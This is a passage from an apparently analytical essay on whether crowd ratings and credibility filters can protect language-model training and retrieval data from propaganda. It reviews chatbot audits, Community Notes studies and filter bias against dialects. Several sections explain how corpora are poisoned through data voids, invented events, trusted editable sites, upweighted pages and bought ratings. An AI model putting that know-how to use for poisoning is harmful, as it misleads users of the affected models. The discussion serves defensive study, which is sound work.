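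More recent audits still disagree. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes how NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports on a study by the think tank Demos, which examined claims from another Russian propaganda organisation. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. The largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), put 6,000 questions to five models.

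| Audit | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Not given | 33.5% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | About 17% supported or strengthened the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 180 | About 25% did not fully debunk the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |
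| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Less than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives |

The percentages measure different things, because GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer included a warning that the claim was doubtful. About 34% of all Mistral's answers and about 20% of Claude's presented the claim as true. Those figures are still far above Greene and Shapiro's, probably because GDI chose questions that reliable news sites had not covered.

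Greene and Shapiro's audit is the better guide to the overall risk, because it used far more questions and drew them from both propaganda and ordinary news. The models agreed with the Kremlin even less often when the questions did not come from propaganda. They sometimes cited the Pravda network, but much less often than reliable news sources. GDI's audit gives a better idea of what happens when an attacker chooses the subject.

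### Missing coverage

A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain most of the citations of the Pravda network they found. Of the 34 answers that cited the network, 14 responded to NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 to questions that closely matched obscure Pravda stories. According to Ridl, a website about Russia, ISD also found that missing information lets propaganda into chatbots' answers.

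GDI gives the example of a false claim that Russia had captured the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. Mainstream outlets had not reported the capture because it had not happened, so a search mostly found Russian reports. When GDI asked Mistral the same question eight times, some answers stated the claim as fact, and others cast doubt on it or did not repeat it.

Missing coverage and deliberate manipulation can together lead a chatbot to use a propaganda site. The chatbot uses the site because reliable pages are lacking, but someone still has to write the propaganda. An attacker can also create the gap in coverage by inventing an event that no real newspaper would have a reason to report.

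GDI tested a filter by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But a similar number of answers agreed with the false claims in each condition (10 in one and 13 in the other). The sample was too small to rule out a benefit, but removing a bad source doesn't guarantee a better answer, because other sites may carry the same claim and a filter can't add reporting that is missing from the search results.

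Publishing reliable information may protect against poisoning more than filtering does. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and others found that fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve models' answers. A filter that excludes small local newspapers because nobody has rated them could therefore make data voids worse.

### Which attacks would a credibility filter discourage?

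A filter would make it harder to poison a corpus by publishing hostile text in bulk on sites without a good reputation. The Pravda network's operators could still write millions of articles cheaply, but they would need to build or acquire credible websites to get those articles into the corpus. The filter would protect best against attacks that need a large share of the text, because those attacks would fail if only a few pages got through.

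A crowd-rating filter would do almost nothing about hostile text on Wikipedia or another trusted site that many people can edit. It also wouldn't remove a false claim repeated by a reputable newspaper. Hu and colleagues warn that filters need to catch nearly every hostile document, and that some poisoned documents look like ordinary text. They recommend checking an agent's commands before it runs them and limiting what it is allowed to do.

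Developers can also check a model's answers. Alber and colleagues compared medical answers with a database of established medical relationships and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Judging by their F1 score of 85.7%, about one in five of the answers they flagged was a false alarm. This kind of check works even if the hostile text came from a trusted source, but it needs a reliable database for each subject.

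Attacks on trusted sites would become more rewarding, especially if the developer gives those sites extra weight. In one Olmo 3 example, the developers repeat the highest-scoring 5% of pages seven times. If repeated copies worked as well as separate documents, which Souly and colleagues did not test, an attacker would need only 36 pages in that group instead of 250.

A filter can also make a hostile page more influential by removing other sources. Suppose a corpus has 20 pages about a local chemical spill, and one of them is a false report on a trusted site. If the filter removes 15 accurate pages because their sites have no rating, the false report's share of the corpus rises from 5% to 20%. Attackers would also have more reason to manipulate the ratings by coordinating accounts or buying votes.

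Developers could reduce these rewards by treating new text on a trusted site as unrated for its first few weeks, so that the site's editors would have time to find and remove a hostile page before it gained extra weight.

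## Whose views do crowd signals leave out?

A filter strict enough to stop most propaganda will also keep out some honest writing. Critics of crowd ratings make three easily confused complaints about this.

Crowd ratings draw three complaints about whose views they leave out. The first is that crowds drop minority opinions, such as a small church's view of medical ethics, which no evidence could prove right or wrong. The second is that crowds drop true claims that most people disbelieve. Most geologists rejected continental drift for about fifty years after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, so a filter that followed their ratings would have removed his work. The third is that nobody rates the writing of groups who don't take part. A developer who fixes one of these problems may not fix the other two.

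### When is a majority right?

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when people should trust a majority vote. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a claim is true. Each votes independently and has the same chance, p, of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 people are, so

chance that the majority is right = sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k)

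where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 101. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. With 1,001 voters, the figures become 99.9% and 0.1%.

Adding raters makes the crowd's verdict more accurate on most claims but less accurate on true claims that people tend to disbelieve. A developer can't tell from the votes alone which kind a given claim is.

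The theorem also requires voters to make their mistakes independently, which people who check claims online rarely do. Suppose the 101 voters take their answers from five news sites, about 20 voters per site, and each site is right 55% of the time. The majority is then right only 59% of the time, the same as for five independent voters.

A shared error can do more damage. Suppose a misleading page tops the search results for a quarter of all claims. If voters are right 25% of the time on those claims and 65% on the rest, their average is still 55%. The majority gets almost all of those claims wrong and almost all of the rest right, so it is right on about 75% overall, and adding voters can't raise that figure.

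Payment can add to the pressure to conform, as it does for Bittensor's small validators.

### A veto for each side

Bridging lets either political side block a note, so the larger side can't outvote the smaller one. Suppose, as a simplified version of X's rule, that a note needs a majority in each of two camps of 101 independent voters. A voter is "right" if they approve an accurate note or reject a false one.

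| Chance that a voter is right | Accurate note passes | False note passes |
|---|---|---|
| 55% in both camps | 71% | 2% |
| 55% in one camp, 45% in the other | 13% | 13% |
| 55% in one camp, 30% in the other | Almost never | 16% |

Bridging works well when both camps are fairly well informed. Requiring approval from both reduces the share of false notes that pass to 2%, from 16% with a single camp. When one camp is badly misinformed, accurate notes almost never pass, and false notes pass slightly more often than accurate ones.

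Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, looked for this problem in about 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings from before March 2025. They estimated the politics of X accounts from the members of parliament they followed, then compared these estimates with the Community Notes viewpoint scale. The scale matched the main political divide fairly well in all 13 countries studied. An account's position on that divide predicted whether notes on its posts fell on the positive or negative side of the scale, with an average AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

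X displayed about 12% of the notes arguing that a post was misleading. It displayed a smaller share of notes about elections than of other notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams and impersonation, which no political group defends, succeeded 39% of the time. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system under-moderates polarising content by design. The pattern fits that explanation, but they didn't check whether the undisplayed election notes were accurate, so it may instead be that partisans write worse notes during elections.

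*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a case where the facts were easy to check. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on June 2, 2026, the Associated Press's automated feed added votes for one group of candidates a minute before it added votes for the group that included the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt. Someone took a screenshot between the two updates, and posts on X claimed that Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Across both updates, he gained 21,870 votes, compared with 12,850 for the incumbent, Karen Bass.

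County records, the Democratic governor's office and the Trump administration's own prosecutor in Los Angeles all contradicted the rumour. Contributors proposed 60 notes on 29 posts that together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, but X displayed none of them. Almost all had plenty of ratings, but raters did not agree on them.

DiResta concludes that disagreement along party lines can block a basic fact-check. This is the most likely explanation, although her article doesn't break the ratings down by viewpoint. Bridging also had a benefit here, because X withheld eight notes that defended the rumour. But a filter that kept only displayed notes would have discarded the 51 accurate notes along with the eight false ones.

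The problem continued into the autumn. NewsGuard examined false claims about the US midterm elections and found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That figure doesn't separate out the posts that had an accurate note waiting for approval.

### What does one viewpoint axis miss?

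Bridging protects a group from being outvoted only if the group lies mostly on one side of the divide that the model measures. In the earlier worked example, a note passed when 35 of 50 raters on each side approved it. If the 30 raters who rejected it all belonged to one religious minority, split evenly between left and right, the model could not represent their shared objection as a separate viewpoint, and the note would still pass. A note that only they found helpful would fail.

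On any divide except the main political one, bridging works much like an ordinary vote with a high threshold. It may protect conservatives and liberals from each other without protecting a small minority from either group.

The main divide also differs between countries. In Japan and Brazil, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the viewpoint scale partly reflected people's attitudes to elites and institutions. Across the 13 countries, a left-right scale and an anti-elite scale together predicted viewpoint factors barely better than the main divide alone (0.813 compared with 0.808). This is reassuring about large political camps, but the researchers could place only accounts that followed at least three members of parliament, so they probably missed groups that have little to do with party politics.

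### Who takes part?

Most posts that people want checked never get a rating. By March 2025, X users had asked for Community Notes on 1.91 million posts, and contributors had proposed notes on only 12.5% of them. X publishes no demographic information about contributors, so outsiders can't tell which groups are missing.

Reddit users' votes helped select training text for GPT-2 and DCLM. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29, according to survey figures that Gururangan and colleagues cite. Wikipedia also has a shortage of female and rural editors. *Alignment Debt* (2025) adds that North America and Western Europe account for a large share of Wikipedia's articles about places, while much of Africa has few. If a developer counted Wikipedia citations as endorsements, a good newspaper in Mali might have hardly any.

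### Whose writing do text filters remove?

Quality classifiers can extend a crowd's preferences to pages that nobody rated. Gururangan and colleagues compared the average scores that their copy of GPT-3's filter gave to newspapers from 968 American high schools. With other factors held equal, a school in an entirely urban county scored about seven percentage points higher than one in an entirely rural county. Doubling local home values added one point. These effects are modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. However, the effects mostly favoured the same places.

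A larger study, *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), found a less consistent pattern. It ran ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. One of them, a copy of GPT-3's filter, removed 33% of pages by home inspectors when set to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, and kept 38% of pages by news correspondents when set to keep only the top 10%.

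Several filters also gave low scores to pages from Asia. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because some pages mixed English with another language. But Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP, and the filters generally kept more pages by individuals than by organisations. The filters mainly selected for certain subjects, which affected some occupations much more than others.

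Filters can also treat dialects differently. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters in *Data Caricatures*. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, than the English the researchers associate with white Americans. Based on their counts, the banned-word list used to filter the C4 corpus removed 37% of the documents that software had identified as African American Language, compared with about 8% of all documents.

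However, the software's labels were rough. Native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the labelled texts they checked, and many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Keeping more of this text would not always represent the community better, because some of it was advertising in which companies imitated the dialect.

Two of the three filters that didn't disfavour African American Language were trained with Wikipedia as an example of good text. This is surprising, since Ziems and colleagues observe that such filters mostly keep Standard American English. Developers therefore need to measure what a filter removes instead of guessing from its training examples.

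The most recent results are more encouraging for languages other than English. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, translated pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with an English classifier, and trained a new classifier to predict those scores from the original text. At all three sizes tested, models trained on the top 10% of pages did slightly better on a test of regional knowledge than models trained without a quality classifier.

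The largest model scored 61.6% on a quiz about national cultures when the multilingual classifier filtered its training text, and 59.3% when a version of the classifier trained only on English did. That gap could be due to chance. The filtered text made up only the last 63 billion tokens of training, after 9.5 trillion others, so the test could easily have missed a larger effect.

A model can also know facts about a region without understanding how people there write. Ziems and colleagues report that language models do worse with non-standard dialects on tasks ranging from translation to question answering. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) traces a bias towards American English from pretraining data into later stages of development, so filters are only part of the cause.

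### When AI writes what the crowd rates

Community Notes now has a feedback loop in which past ratings shape the notes that people rate next. X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones in June 2026, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The researchers, who all work on the programme, describe the process:

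1. A model trained on past outcomes picks the posts on which a note is likely to succeed.
2. Two language models draft notes. X trained one of them on what people had previously found helpful.
3. Other models reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. One compares each draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures.
4. After submission, another model deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings.

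The first step narrows what people get to rate. The largest list of candidate posts included 73% of the posts on which a human-written note succeeded. After the first model made its selection, that share fell to 56%. The AI writer therefore skipped about a quarter of the listed posts on which people had agreed. It would presumably also learn to avoid subjects on which people usually don't agree, like the Los Angeles vote count, though Miller and colleagues didn't test this.

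Other effects are still conjecture. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* warned in 2025 that AI writers might settle on a bland, inoffensive style, learn to make false notes persuasive, or discourage human writers, but it didn't measure any of these. Miller and colleagues found that 30% of posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal, so people were still covering subjects that the software missed. Another 42% had only AI notes. The researchers think contributors saw no need for an alternative, but some may have lost interest in writing.

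De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied notes that an AI drafts and then revises in response to raters' suggestions. The notes generally became more helpful, especially after someone challenged the main claim. But X displayed them less often than notes written only by people or only by AI, largely because too few people rated them.

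There is less evidence of a loop in pretraining. The classifier that Sabolčec and colleagues adapted was trained on grades given by Llama 3, so one model's judgments can already select text for other models in more than 100 languages. Those models could plausibly then write articles that a later crowd approves, but this has not been measured. If each round doubled the odds in favour of an approved style, that style's share would rise from 70% to about 95% in three rounds, though the actual effect could be close to zero.

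### When is a consensus earned?

Some claims are unpopular because the evidence is against them, and a filter that down-weights them is doing its job. Condorcet's reasoning supports this defence when people judge independently. Suppose 101 voters, each right 55% of the time, reject a claim by 60 votes to 41. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are

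(0.55 / 0.45)^(60 − 41) ≈ 45 to 1

If the voters had all copied five equally reliable sites that split three to two, the odds would be only 1.2 to 1. The number of people who agree therefore matters less than the number of separate pieces of evidence they have.

In Los Angeles, the county's records and the Associated Press's account of its own feed supported the same conclusion, and officials from both parties accepted it. The raters didn't share this evidence-based consensus. A developer who wanted to respect such a consensus would have done better to check the records than to wait for the raters to agree.

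Evidence sometimes persuades people across political lines. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X displayed 21% of American notes that cited professional fact-checkers, significantly more than average. The share was 27% when the note's author was on the right. Fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to settle, which would account for some of the difference.

This defence covers factual claims, but it doesn't justify removing a minority's religious or moral opinions, because agreement among other people is not evidence against those opinions.

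### Which remedies would help?

A developer could use several competing lists and remove only the sites that all of them reject. Suppose three lists each reject 90% of unreliable sites and 10% of reliable ones. If their errors were independent, this rule would remove 73% of unreliable sites and only 0.1% of reliable ones. If their errors were identical, it would remove the same sites as a single list. Real lists fall between these two cases.

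Competing lists might ease the dispute over Wikipedia's alleged political slant, since conservatives could compile one of them. But the people compiling any list could then protect a propaganda site by leaving it off.

Appeals could correct individual errors if publishers knew a filter had excluded their pages. In the earlier example of a million pages, the filter wrongly removed 98,000 reliable ones. If the owners of 1% of those pages appealed and won, 97,020 would still be missing. Large companies with lawyers and propagandists with a strong interest in being included would be the most likely to appeal. Different people would also need to judge the appeal, since the original crowd would probably repeat its verdict.

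Labeling pages instead of removing them would better preserve minority views, as long as the labels distinguished pages that raters rejected from pages they disagreed about and pages they never saw. A retrieval system could then look for primary records when raters were evenly split. Labels are less promising for pretraining, because models have sometimes learned claims as true even when the text was marked as false.

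Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published the "surprisingly popular" method in 2017 to recover truths that only a minority knows. Each person answers a question and predicts how other people will answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

| Answer | People | Average prediction of the "yes" share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65 | 85% |
| No | 35 | 70% |

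On average, people predict that about 80% will say yes, but only 65% do. "No" gets 35%, more than the roughly 20% people expected, so the method correctly picks "no". It works because people who know that the capital is Canberra also know that many others will get it wrong.

Believers in a conspiracy theory think that most people are wrong. Suppose 40 of 100 raters believe a false rumour about vote-counting and predict that 30% of people will agree with them. The other 60 predict that 20% will believe it. The average prediction is 24%, but 40% believe the rumour, so the "surprisingly popular" method picks it over the truth. A coordinated group could also make its answer look surprisingly popular by submitting low predictions. The method is therefore better suited to specialist facts than to disputed elections.

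None of these methods produces ratings for groups that nobody has rated. A developer would have to recruit enough people who know the language, dialect or local press that their disagreements show. Deas and colleagues' three annotators were all native speakers of African American Language with training in linguistics, yet they agreed about which texts reinforced stereotypes no more often than they would have by chance.
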